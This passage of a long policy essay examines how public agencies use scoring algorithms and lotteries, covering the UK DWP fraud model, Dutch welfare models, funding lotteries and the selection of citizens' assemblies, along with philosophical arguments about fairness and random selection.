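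The savings are much less impressive than the lift. In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's top civil servant put the direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests (Schofield, 2025). DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. If the lift was 2.9 throughout, the same number of random checks would have led to about 2,400 rejections, so the model would account for the other 4,600, worth at most £1.1 million a year.

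It is unclear whether that covers the model's cost. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether the model had saved more than DWP had spent on it, the department did not say. Schofield argues that better controls overall prevented far more fraud indirectly. Estimated losses fell from £100–150 million over 18 months before the controls to £0–60 million in 2024–25. But DWP introduced several controls and changed its definition of this fraud, so nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the model.

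The direct savings also leave out a benefit to claimants. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department used to require everyone to attend an appointment before it would pay an advance. Using the model instead of checking everyone spares many honest people a delay and a trip. But a random check of the same size would spare just as many, so this benefit supports selective checking more than it supports the model.

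### Who the UK model flagged

The fairness assessment found large differences between groups. The model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, and staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. The model therefore found more of what staff considered fraud among non-UK nationals, but the share of requests that were flagged and then approved was also more than twice as large for them. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for citizens' rights, inspected confidential information about the model and was satisfied that it does not use nationality as a risk factor. The model could still use other details that differ between nationalities.

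The model was less accurate for older claimants. It flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and flagged requests from the older group were 42 percent less likely to be rejected. Among people aged 66 and over, who were only 0.1 percent of the sample, flagged requests were 77 percent less likely to be rejected. If the 35-to-44 group is typical, the hit rate for the oldest claimants was about two-thirds of what a random draw from all requests would give, so a system that beats random selection overall can still do worse than it for some groups.

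DWP treats a disparity as a good sign when the two measures point the same way, so that the model flags a group less often and staff are also less likely to reject that group's flagged requests. This test is too lenient because it ignores the size of the two differences. The model flagged requests from couples 17 percent less often than those from single claimants, but staff were 76 percent less likely to reject the flagged requests from couples. DWP classed this result as consistent. It classed the result for people aged 45 to 54 as inconsistent, although the mismatch was smaller. The model flagged their requests 35 percent more often than those from people aged 35 to 44, and staff were 14 percent less likely to reject the flagged ones.

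A wrong flag seems to do little harm in this case, since the median delay for flagged requests that staff approved was one day. DWP found minimal concerns about discrimination, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It could not test for differences by race or sex, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes another model that DWP was testing in November 2026 to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Staff again made all the decisions. A wrong flag could be worse for existing claims, since a review may put someone's regular income at risk.

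### Two Dutch welfare models

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model between 2017 and 2021 to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model did about 50 percent better than random selection, a lift of 1.5. The city trained it on data from past investigations, so the data had the selective labels problem. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Wired obtained the model and reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Random selection would have found fewer problems but would not have singled out any of these groups.

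Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, adjusted it, and consulted a panel of benefit recipients and advocates, who opposed the project. It then ran a live pilot in 2023, in which the model replaced the old way of choosing applications. The city did not set aside any applications to be chosen by the old method or at random.

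The city could count how many of the applications flagged by the model had problems, but it had no comparison to show how many its caseworkers or random selection would have found among the same applicants. Results from earlier months are a poor substitute, because the applicants and the investigators may have changed. The city dropped the model after the pilot. It could have learned much more at almost no extra cost by tossing a coin to assign each application to the old or the new method.

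### Using old lotteries to test new systems

Agencies that already make some choices at random can estimate an algorithm's value before they buy it. OSHA had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random, which let Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate how much an inspection helps at different kinds of workplaces. They used those estimates to find that better targeting could have averted up to twice as many injuries.

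That figure is an estimate, not the result of a field trial, and it compares the model with the inspections OSHA actually made, which were not chosen purely at random. The Swiss experience suggests that the gain could shrink in practice, for example because OSHA has to spread inspectors across regions or because injury patterns change after the model is trained. Even half the estimated gain would still be very valuable. OSHA could measure the actual gain by randomly assigning sites to either the model or its usual method, then inspecting the sites that each method selects from its group.

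Brazil's corruption audits offer an even better opportunity because, for years, the federal government chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery. The economists Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni used the audit results to train a model that predicts corruption from municipal budgets. In their simulations, auditing the municipalities with the highest scores detected almost twice as many corrupt ones as the same number of random audits. This estimate is also more credible than Rotterdam's because the lottery, not auditors' suspicions, determined which municipalities were in the training data. But it assumes that mayors would not change how they fill in their budgets after learning that an algorithm uses them to select audits.

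### When managers know more than the algorithm

In 2023, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested an algorithm against its managers at assigning cases to legal analysts. The agency had a large backlog of cases against companies, and managers normally chose the analyst for each one. OEFA built the algorithm to maximize the number of cases completed, given their complexity, their legal deadlines and each analyst's capacity. It used optimization rather than machine learning. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes the experiment, which included 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. A random draw decided whether each analyst got cases from the algorithm or from a manager.

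Cases that the program assigned were about 5 percentage points less likely to be finished by the end of the year than cases that managers assigned. About 40 percent of all cases were finished by then. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and only after adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts. OEFA also cancelled seven of the managers' 46 lists before the work began, but only two of the program's 58. Neither fines nor appeals differed clearly between the groups, so the managers do not seem to have gained speed by accepting sloppier work.

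The most likely explanation is that the managers knew their staff. They tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. The program mostly did not, and its losses were concentrated in those cases. Much of what managers knew, such as who wrote well or worked reliably under pressure, was not in the agency's data. The managers may also have done better than usual because they had fewer analysts to assign work to during the experiment.

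No one in this experiment received cases by lottery. A lottery would have ignored skills, deadlines and workloads, so the program might have beaten it easily. But a lottery would have been the wrong baseline for OEFA, where the real alternative to the program was assignment by managers. Ferreira and Cermeño León mention two other studies that compare officials' judgment with something simpler. One, in Senegal, compared tax audits chosen by inspectors with audits chosen by a risk-scoring algorithm. The other, in India, compared environmental inspections chosen by officials with inspections chosen at random. They read the research as showing that reducing officials' discretion can hurt performance when officials know things that are not in the data.

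### What separates the successes from the failures

How much an algorithm improves on the old procedure seems to depend a good deal on how much information that procedure used. SEM's officers normally place refugees without meeting them or considering their job prospects, so even a few facts about each person were an improvement. OEFA's managers, by contrast, worked with their analysts every day. An agency can check this before buying an algorithm by comparing its officials' choices with a random sample. If the officials do only slightly better than random selection, an algorithm has plenty of room to improve on them, but if they do much better, the agency should find out what they know before replacing them.

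The stakes in each case matter as much as accuracy. DWP's model has a lift of 2.9, but each rejected request saved about £700 at most, and there were only around 2,300 rejections a year. GeoMatch has a smaller effect, but it applies to every refugee it places and costs little to run. It improves a decision the government must make anyway, whereas every extra fraud check takes up an official's time and may delay payment to an honest person.

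A comparison group shows when a system is failing, but it can be slow to do so. SEM measured employment over three years, so it could not have known in 2021 that GeoMatch was doing no better than random assignment. An agency that wants earlier warning should also track an earlier result, such as employment after six months, as long as it has checked that this predicts the outcome it cares about.

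The Swiss result probably did not depend on the officers' ability to tell a good recommendation from a random one. They had the final say, but they accepted about 97 percent of recommendations, whether these came from GeoMatch or were random. Bansak and colleagues write that predictive tools can improve decisions when they support officials instead of replacing them, but their trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Human judgment may well have mattered more in Peru, where managers had useful knowledge to add, but OEFA did not test a version in which they could correct the program's lists.

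## When fairness calls for a lottery although a score exists

Choosing by score can work better than a lottery, as it probably did with GeoMatch in Switzerland, and still leave people with a fair complaint. Suppose three families need one vacant public flat, and their claims score 3, 2 and 1 for strength. If the housing office gives the flat to the first family, the second can object that it also needed a home and never had a chance of getting this one. The philosopher John Broome set out the best-known defense of that complaint in 1990.

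### A chance as a partial substitute

Broome's argument has four premises. People can have claims to a good, meaning that someone owes it to them because of their need, merit or desert. Fairness requires meeting claims in proportion to their strength. Some goods, such as a flat or a kidney, cannot be divided into proportional shares. And a chance of getting the good is a partial substitute for getting it, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction". He concludes that fairness requires a lottery, with equal chances for equal claims and higher chances for stronger ones.

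For the flat, each family's chance is its claim divided by the total of 6, so the chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If there are two flats, the lottery can draw one winner at a time, in proportion to the claims of those still waiting, as Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. The first family then gets a flat with probability 1/2 + (1/3 × 3/4) + (1/6 × 3/5), or 0.85, and the other two with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.42, so the chances are no longer in the ratio 3:2:1. Keeping that ratio would mean chances of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which would make the first family certain of a flat. The paper requires only that stronger claims get better odds and that everyone with a claim gets some chance.

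Broome treats fairness as purely comparative, so the office could satisfy it by leaving the flat empty, since no family would then do better than another. Broome accepts this, and thinks we must weigh fairness against the good a choice would do. *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) describes weighted lotteries for rescue cases as a way to balance comparative fairness against absolute fairness, which concerns how far each person's claim is met.

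Most scores don't measure how strong a person's claim is. GeoMatch, for example, predicts where a refugee is likely to find work. That is a good reason to send her there, but it is little evidence of what anyone owes her. An agency that turned such predictions directly into lottery odds would be using the wrong weights.

### Keeping bad reasons out

The political scientist Peter Stone defends lotteries on the grounds that a draw uses no reasons at all, so it keeps bad reasons such as prejudice or favoritism out of a decision. He calls this the "sanitizing effect" in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* and argues that the usual cases for lotteries all depend on it, whether they appeal to fairness, incentives or the lack of any decisive reason. A draw also keeps out good reasons. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw*, Stone therefore thinks a lottery is proper when the bad reasons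 it excludes outweigh the good ones.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions when the official is honest and knows exactly how strong each claim is. Stone's case for a lottery then no longer applies, because there are no bad reasons to exclude, but Broome would still want the second family to have its one-in-three chance. The arguments also differ over weighted lotteries. If Rotterdam had used its welfare model's scores as lottery weights, people with poor Dutch would still have faced more investigations, because the weights would have included the bad reasons. An equal draw would have excluded those reasons, but also whatever the model got right.

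### Uncertain scores

Jain and his co-authors apply Broome's theory to machine learning, and add that nobody knows the true strength of a claim. A model estimates it from the records of other people with similar details, but those details often don't distinguish one person from another. In one census dataset researchers often use to predict income, 95 percent of people have recorded details that match those of both high and low earners. Models of similar accuracy can also disagree about the same person. Always following one model's ranking therefore treats small and possibly meaningless differences in score as real differences in the strength of people's claims.

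Jain and colleagues tested how much a lottery would reduce accuracy, using 2003 records of 78,294 Swiss jobseekers, of whom 44 percent stayed out of work for at least a year. They assumed that an agency could help a quarter of the jobseekers. When they chose the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 percent of those chosen stayed out of work that long, averaged over three kinds of model, compared with 44 percent for an equal draw. They then gave half the places to the people with the highest scores and drew the rest by weighted lottery among people near the cutoff. This lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, which keeps about 96 percent of the gain over an equal draw.

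They could reduce the loss of accuracy further by using chance where the model was least sure. They trained 11 versions of a model on different halves of the data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter was guaranteed help, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had placed them there. With one type of model, this method allocated 32 percent of the places by lot and lost 0.2 points, while the same amount of randomness near the cutoff lost 0.6. These figures measure how well the method identified people at risk, not those who would gain most from help, but they are good evidence that an agency can often give many more people a chance with little loss of accuracy.

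The case for a lottery is stronger when decisions are repeated. A place on a good course can improve someone's record and raise their score for the next opportunity, so an early mistake can affect a person's chances for years. A draw at each stage gives them another chance. Disagreement among officials also introduces some variation, but Jain and his co-authors don't consider it an adequate substitute, because human bias often disadvantages the same groups each time.

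### Several agencies using one score

Suppose the same people apply to five grant schemes, each run by a different agency, and each agency rejects half of them. If the agencies hold independent lotteries, each applicant has a (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, chance of being rejected by all five. If the agencies all use the same score and cutoff, they reject the same people, so half of the applicants get nothing. The average applicant wins 2.5 grants in both cases.

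Creel and Hellman (2022) were among the first to raise this worry, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, and there is now some data on it. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used screening software from one vendor, pymetrics. The software recommended against 41.8 percent of applications on average, and those applications usually went no further. If each decision had been independent at that rate, about 3 percent of people who applied for four jobs would have failed the screening for all four, but 10 percent did. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 percent failed every time, which would have been extremely rare if the decisions had been independent.

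Some of that gap may be legitimate, because weaker applicants should fail more often. The researchers did not test whether the scores predicted good work. They point out that rejections in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US firms, looked independent of one another. But that experiment used résumés designed to be about equally appealing, so we should expect roughly that result.

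Buying software from different vendors may not solve the problem either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked a quarter of applicants at random, independently of the others, the share would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

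*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the best reply to the exclusion argument. If the number of places is fixed and each person can take only one, the same number of people miss out whether or not the agencies share a score. In the example above, the first agency would take the top half, and the second would have room for everyone else. So the 1/32 calculation applies to things a person can receive several of, such as grants or licenses, but not to a fixed stock of flats or school places.

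The fairness argument for a lottery also applies to burdens. If five regulators each inspect one business in ten by separate draws, a given business has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being inspected by all five. If they all use the same risk score and inspect the highest-scoring tenth, one business in ten is inspected by all five.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared score would leave out the same people year after year, since a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications, and someone who has received help usually needs it less. This argument is reasonable for hiring but less convincing for welfare models that depend on age or household type, which claimants can do little about.

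### The trouble with cutoffs

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that applying one cutoff to everybody, as agencies that want to be fair usually do, can itself be unfair. In a talk, *Justification, Decision Thresholds, and Randomness*, she notes that work on fair machine learning generally takes equal treatment to include using the same threshold for all, and objects that a threshold fails to respect people's claims in proportion to their strength. For example, if a school admits every child who scores 70 or more, a child with 70 is certain to get in, while a child with 69 has no chance, just like a child with 20.

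Many people accept lotteries only for breaking ties. Broome replies that if equal claims call for equal chances, a slightly weaker claim surely deserves some chance. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious and say that he gives no real argument for it. Fairness might require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, gives a new argument for Broome's view that concerns criteria that are both arbitrary and highly standardized. A pass mark of 70 is arbitrary if 68 would have served just as well. If only one school uses it, a child who just misses it can try elsewhere, but if every school in the region uses it, the same arbitrary choice counts against that child everywhere. The tie-break view also has a practical weakness, because it makes fairness depend on rounding. Two children may tie at 70 in whole marks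 but not in decimals.

Vredenburgh also defends lotteries against the charge that they are no better than other arbitrary methods, such as alphabetical order. Spiekermann's *Good reasons for losers* helps explain why lotteries might be better. He argues that the loser of a fair process should be able to hear, truthfully, that the result could easily have gone the other way. This is true of a real draw but not of an alphabetical list, even if nobody knew in advance whose name came first. A noisy score has the same defect, because once the agency has fixed its model and data, the person just below the cutoff is certain to lose.

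### Emergency care, school places and fraud checks

In emergency care, a lottery can lead to more deaths than choosing by prognosis. Suppose that two patients need the last ventilator, that neither can survive without it, and that one would have a 51 percent chance with it and the other 49 percent. Over 100 such cases, tossing a coin would save 50 people on average, and always choosing the better prognosis would save 51. Many people would accept one extra death in 100 cases to give both patients a chance. If the figures are 90 and 30 percent, a draw weighted 3 to 1 toward the patient with the better prognosis would save 75 people on average, while always choosing that patient would save 90, and the 15 extra deaths would be very hard to justify to anyone.

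Broome's theory might recommend even worse odds here, since both patients will die without the ventilator and so arguably have equal claims. He can still say that the lives saved outweigh the unfairness. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries on fairness grounds too. He thinks that if one patient would die without a medicine and another would only lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a draw. Hospitals should therefore limit draws to patients with similar needs and prospects. Jain and his colleagues set a similar limit, leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw.

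School places are a much better case for a lottery. Most children have similar claims to a place at a popular school, and those who lose the draw still go to school somewhere. An article in the Irish Times' *Unthinkable* on whether colleges should award places by lottery reports Stone's argument that a lottery is preferable to distributing goods for bad reasons. Test scores bring in one such reason, because they partly reflect which parents could pay for coaching. A college would probably still need a minimum standard to avoid admitting students who can't follow the course.

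Checks for welfare fraud are a harder case because the agency is distributing a burden. Elster notes in *Taming Chance* that lots can allocate burdens and tasks as well as goods. An honest person's claim to be left alone is no weaker when other people with the same household type have cheated, so honest claimants should have similar chances of being checked. But the office can't tell who is honest before it checks, and an equal draw also protects people who are cheating.

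A sensible compromise gives every claimant some chance of a check and limits how often the score can select the same person. The benefits office's random holdout of 500 checks would already give everyone a 5 percent chance. The office can also make checks shorter and less intrusive, an option that doctors with one ventilator don't have. Jain and his co-authors rule out randomizing criminal verdicts, because each defendant has a right to a judgment on the facts. The same reasoning applies to fraud, so an agency may draw lots to decide whose claim to examine but never to decide whether someone cheated.

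### Waste, real differences and missing reasons

Critics of lotteries often say that they waste the information in the score. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) provides good evidence for this, using 10,625 papers that a computer science conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted a few more, those with the highest average review scores would have earned more citations than a random draw, at all four numbers of extra places tested. When the number of extra places was 10 percent of the papers accepted, choosing papers that one reviewer liked far more than the others did was about as good as a lottery. Choosing by average score beat this single-reviewer method by 7.75 percentile points (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09).

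However, Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, whereas funders usually draw only among proposals that have passed a quality check. Scores are much less informative close to the funding line. Wang cites a study of Australian grants by Graves and colleagues (2011), who estimated that 59 percent of the 620 funded projects could have lost their funding with a different set of reviewers. A draw among proposals with such close scores therefore discards little reliable information.

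A lottery can also disregard real differences between people. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of two people whose claims justify chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the good to the first person outright (1 and 0) is closer to those fair chances than tossing a coin (0.5 and 0.5). So even someone who accepts Broome's theory should sometimes prefer a ranking to an equal draw. This objection is strong against equal lotteries among all applicants but weak against draws among people with similar claims.

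The loss of reasons is harder to solve. A score can show rejected applicants what to improve, and an appeal can correct a wrong entry, but applicants learn nothing from losing a draw. Spiekermann's answer, that the loser could easily have won, gives them a reason to accept the result but doesn't help with their next application. An agency can reduce this loss by explaining who qualified and how it set the odds, so that chance replaces reasons only at the last step. When a score separates applicants by only a tenth of a point, telling the loser the margin is hardly a better reason than telling them they lost a draw.

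### Lotteries in research funding

Research funders have put these ideas into practice more than most public bodies. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed having reviewers pick out the strongest proposals and then choosing among them by lottery. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), funders including the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council have drawn at random from proposals above a quality threshold. The paper also raises a version of Hooker's objection, that a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one under this design.

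Other funders accept the best proposals outright, reject the worst, and choose among the rest by a lottery with equal chances. That protects the strongest proposals, but it creates two new cutoffs. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with two awards. The top proposal is certain to win one, and the next two each have a 1/2 chance of the other. If a reviewer raises the fourth proposal's score by one point, it joins the lottery, and its chance rises from 0 to 1/3. The paper also reports that, in real reviews from two conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, a one-point change in one review could change an applicant's chance by more than 0.3.

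They suggest making the odds rise steadily with the score. A proposal with score u gets the chance

p = w × u + b, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1

The funder chooses the slope w, then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of awards. With two awards, a slope of 2, and scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, b is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, its chance rises only to 0.3. A steeper slope brings the method closer to a ranking, and a flatter one brings it closer to an equal lottery. This design seems the best so far for an agency that trusts its scores only roughly. It gives similar claims similar chances, as Broome wants, and keeps hopeless cases from winning, as Hooker wants.

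Evaluations of actual funding lotteries are encouraging but limited. The British Academy began drawing lots among fundable proposals in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications then rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 percent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. Since the two shares rose together, these researchers' larger share of awards probably came mostly from their larger share of applications, and much less from fairer selection.

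Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programs. They too found a large rise in applications, especially from Asian and British Asian researchers. Unless the budget also grew, each applicant's chance of funding fell.

In 2024, a German foundation for innovation in higher education drew 500 winners by lottery from 5,792 eligible short outlines, invited them to write full proposals, and funded 152 after peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million if all interested applicants had written full proposals. Women's share of awards rose from 38.0 percent in 2022 to 47.4 percent, although the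 increase could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 to 18 percentage points. However, the 2022 round was first come, first served, which may have put off people with less free time, so the figures don't show that a lottery does better for women than ordinary peer review.

Applicants split almost evenly over which system they preferred overall, but only 35 percent favored the lottery on fairness. Broome's theory partly supports those who did not, because the foundation drew lots before anyone had judged the outlines. Strong and weak ideas therefore had the same chance of reaching a reviewer.

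## Citizens' assemblies: how members are drawn and how well they decide

Funders that use lotteries still need reviewers to judge proposals, whereas a citizens' assembly uses a lottery to pick the people who do the judging. Chance only partly determines who becomes a member, because most people who are invited decline, and organizers then have to adjust for who is left.

Organizers usually invite thousands of people at random by letter or phone, form a pool from those who volunteer, and draw from that pool a panel that meets a set of quotas. A quota sets the lowest and highest number of members from a group, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. In Germany, municipalities hold their own population registers, so organizers of a national assembly must choose cities before they can choose people to invite. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests ways of choosing the cities on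 data from Germany's assembly on nutrition.

### Who volunteered in British Columbia

In 2003, the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly to review how it elects its legislature. The assembly's technical report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), shows how many people each step of the selection process removed.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Staff sent a letter | 23,034 |
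| Replied that they were interested | 1,715 |
| Received an invitation to a selection meeting | 1,441 |
| Attended a meeting | 964 |
| Stayed in the final draw | 914 |
| Won a seat in the draw | 158 |

Only 7.4 percent of the people who got a letter volunteered. The figure of 15,800 letters on the assembly's web page *How members were selected* covers only the first mailing. Staff had to send thousands more because so few people replied in some districts. About 10 percent of people aged 56 to 70 replied, compared with 4 percent of those over 70 and less than 3 percent of women over 70.

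At the meetings, staff put the names of willing people in envelopes and drew one man and one woman for each of the 79 districts, which balanced sex and geography exactly. Staff had balanced the invitations by age, but they did not control age in the final draw. As a result, people aged 56 to 70 got 28 percent of the seats, although they were 17 percent of adults, and people over 70 got 6 percent, although they were 14 percent of adults. The draw also selected almost nobody with Aboriginal ancestry, so the chair got permission to add an Aboriginal man and an Aboriginal woman, which brought the assembly to 161 members, including the chair.

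Quotas can correct imbalances like these, but only for traits that organizers record. Suppose 20 percent of people follow politics closely, and 20 percent of that group volunteer, compared with 4 percent of everyone else. About 7 percent of people would then volunteer overall, much as in British Columbia, but more than half of the volunteers would follow politics closely. Quotas for age and sex would do little to correct this, because the young women who volunteer would also be unusually interested in politics.

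British Columbia's response rate was not unusually low. Some large assemblies have had rates just under 4 percent, and the organizers of a one-day forum in Brussels needed 50,000 phone calls to recruit about 700 people.

Assemblies also lose people after the draw. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in Canada and the United States. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out more often than others. Organizers often keep alternates ready, but they must choose them before they know who will leave. The paper's method uses past dropout rates to pick the alternates most likely to restore the quotas, and in tests on real panels it worked better than the usual methods.

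Only one member of British Columbia's assembly resigned during its eleven months of work. The technical report suggests that asking people repeatedly to confirm their interest strengthened their commitment. These requests probably also filtered out people who were less sure they could spare the time. An organizer may therefore have to choose between a panel whose members stay and one that resembles the public.

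### Making the chances as equal as the quotas allow

Quotas make a panel look more like the public, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose a panel of 40 needs 26 people without a degree, and only 52 of the 400 volunteers lack one. Each of those 52 has a 50 percent chance of a seat, and each graduate has a 4 percent chance. Any selection method that meets the quota will produce this gap, and a poor method can make the chances even more unequal.

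Older software picked members one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tested one such program on the volunteer pools of ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the program gave some volunteers almost no chance. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal draw would have given each a 6.4 percent chance. The program gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 percent.

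The LEXIMIN algorithm raises the lowest chance of selection for any pool member as far as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest odds of drawing each one. It then looks for another valid panel that would make the odds fairer, adds it, and recalculates, repeating this until no further panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel using the final odds. In the largest pool, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6 percent. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance was between 26 and 65 percent of what an equal draw would give.

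LEXIMIN raised many volunteers' chances of being selected. In the median pool, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under the older program than anyone had under LEXIMIN. The Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

### What a more random draw adds

LEXIMIN controls each person's chance of selection but not which people serve together. It often draws from a short list of panels, so some volunteers may almost always appear together and others never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes the simpler principle of giving every valid panel the same chance. Drawing random panels from the volunteers until one met all the quotas would achieve this, but it would take far too long in practice. The paper's algorithm, MAXENTROPY, therefore counts the ways of completing a partial panel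 and uses those counts to speed up the search.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a panel of two must include one man, one woman, one graduate and one non-graduate. Ten people volunteer: four female graduates, four male non-graduates, one female non-graduate and one male graduate. There are 17 valid panels. Sixteen pair a female graduate with a male non-graduate, and the other pairs the female non-graduate with the male graduate.

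| Method | Chance for each of the last two people | Chance for each of the other eight | Panels that could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN, with the shortest list | 20% | 20% | 5 |
| MAXENTROPY | 6% | 24% | 17 |
| Maximum randomness with LEXIMIN's chances | 20% | 20% | 17 |

LEXIMIN can give everyone an equal chance of serving by using five panels, each with a 20 percent chance, but each woman with a degree would then always serve with the same man. MAXENTROPY gives each of the 17 panels a 1/17 chance, so the last two people, who appear in only one panel, have only a 1/17 chance of serving. De Azevedo and Gölz also offer a combined method that keeps LEXIMIN's chances for individuals and is otherwise as random as possible. Here it would give the last two people's panel a 20 percent chance and each of the other panels 5 percent.

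De Azevedo and Gölz tested the methods on 86 real selection problems, and MAXENTROPY could draw a panel for 78. In the 47 problems where they could compare fairness, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 3.4 percent under MAXENTROPY, 8.0 percent under LEXIMIN and 2.1 percent under the older program. However, MAXENTROPY's panels had more varied combinations of traits, such as age together with education. They also removed one quota at a time to see whether panels would still meet it by chance. LEXIMIN's short lists of possible panels often contained none that met the removed quota, while MAXENTROPY could always draw such a panel if one existed.

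This matters because organizers can't set a quota for everything relevant to a topic. The combined method therefore looks like the best choice when it finishes in time, but it finished in time with LEXIMIN's selection chances in only 48 problems. None of these methods can represent people who never volunteered.

Volunteers can also lie to improve their odds. A graduate who claims to have no degree may join a group with few volunteers and many reserved seats. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that LEXIMIN is especially vulnerable because it raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, and that some volunteers could guarantee themselves a seat. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, MAXENTROPY limits the gains from lying as well as any method can. Checking documents would also help, though it might deter some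 of the people who are least likely to volunteer.

### What members learn and how their views change

Deliberative polls provide the best evidence on how deliberation affects people. Researchers survey a random sample, bring participants together to read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. In eight polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52 to 84 percent. Many people credit the polls with encouraging the state's later wind power boom, although tax credits and a state renewable energy requirement also encouraged it.

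In America in One Room, one of the largest experiments of this kind, more than 500 registered US voters spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing five national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Republicans and Democrats began very far apart on 26 policy proposals and moved closer on 22 of them. Nineteen of those shifts were statistically significant. Democrats' warmth toward Republicans also rose by 13 points and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats by 14, according to *America in One Room*, an account by NORC, the research organization that recruited the voters.

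A control group answered the same questions without attending, which makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after survey. But the comparison was not fully random. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, reports that the organizers randomly assigned people to the two groups, and that 2,741 people in the group eligible to attend filled in the first questionnaire. Only 526 of them (19 percent) attended, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be more willing to change their minds.

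Comparing everyone in the two assigned groups would remove this bias but make the effect hard to detect. If attending moved opinion by 10 points, the difference between the full groups would be only about 2 points, roughly the standard error for groups of this size.

Participants also later drifted back toward their old views, though they remained more involved in civic life, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). A follow-up about a year later found that participants voted differently from the control group. An assembly's vote may therefore be a poor forecast of what even its own members will think a year later. The drift does not prove that the original change was a mistake, because participants had returned to their usual news and friends.

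Evidence from government-run assemblies is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens’ Assemblies* uses the random selection of members for Lisbon's assembly as a natural experiment. Two full days of discussion increased members' knowledge of the issues and their sense that government responds to people like them. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, an earlier version of the study, found no evidence of spillover. A meta-analysis of 100 studies of participation published between 1980 and 2020 also found that bodies like these improve members' knowledge and reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that members learn, but learning does not guarantee that they will vote for good policies.

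### What became of the recommendations

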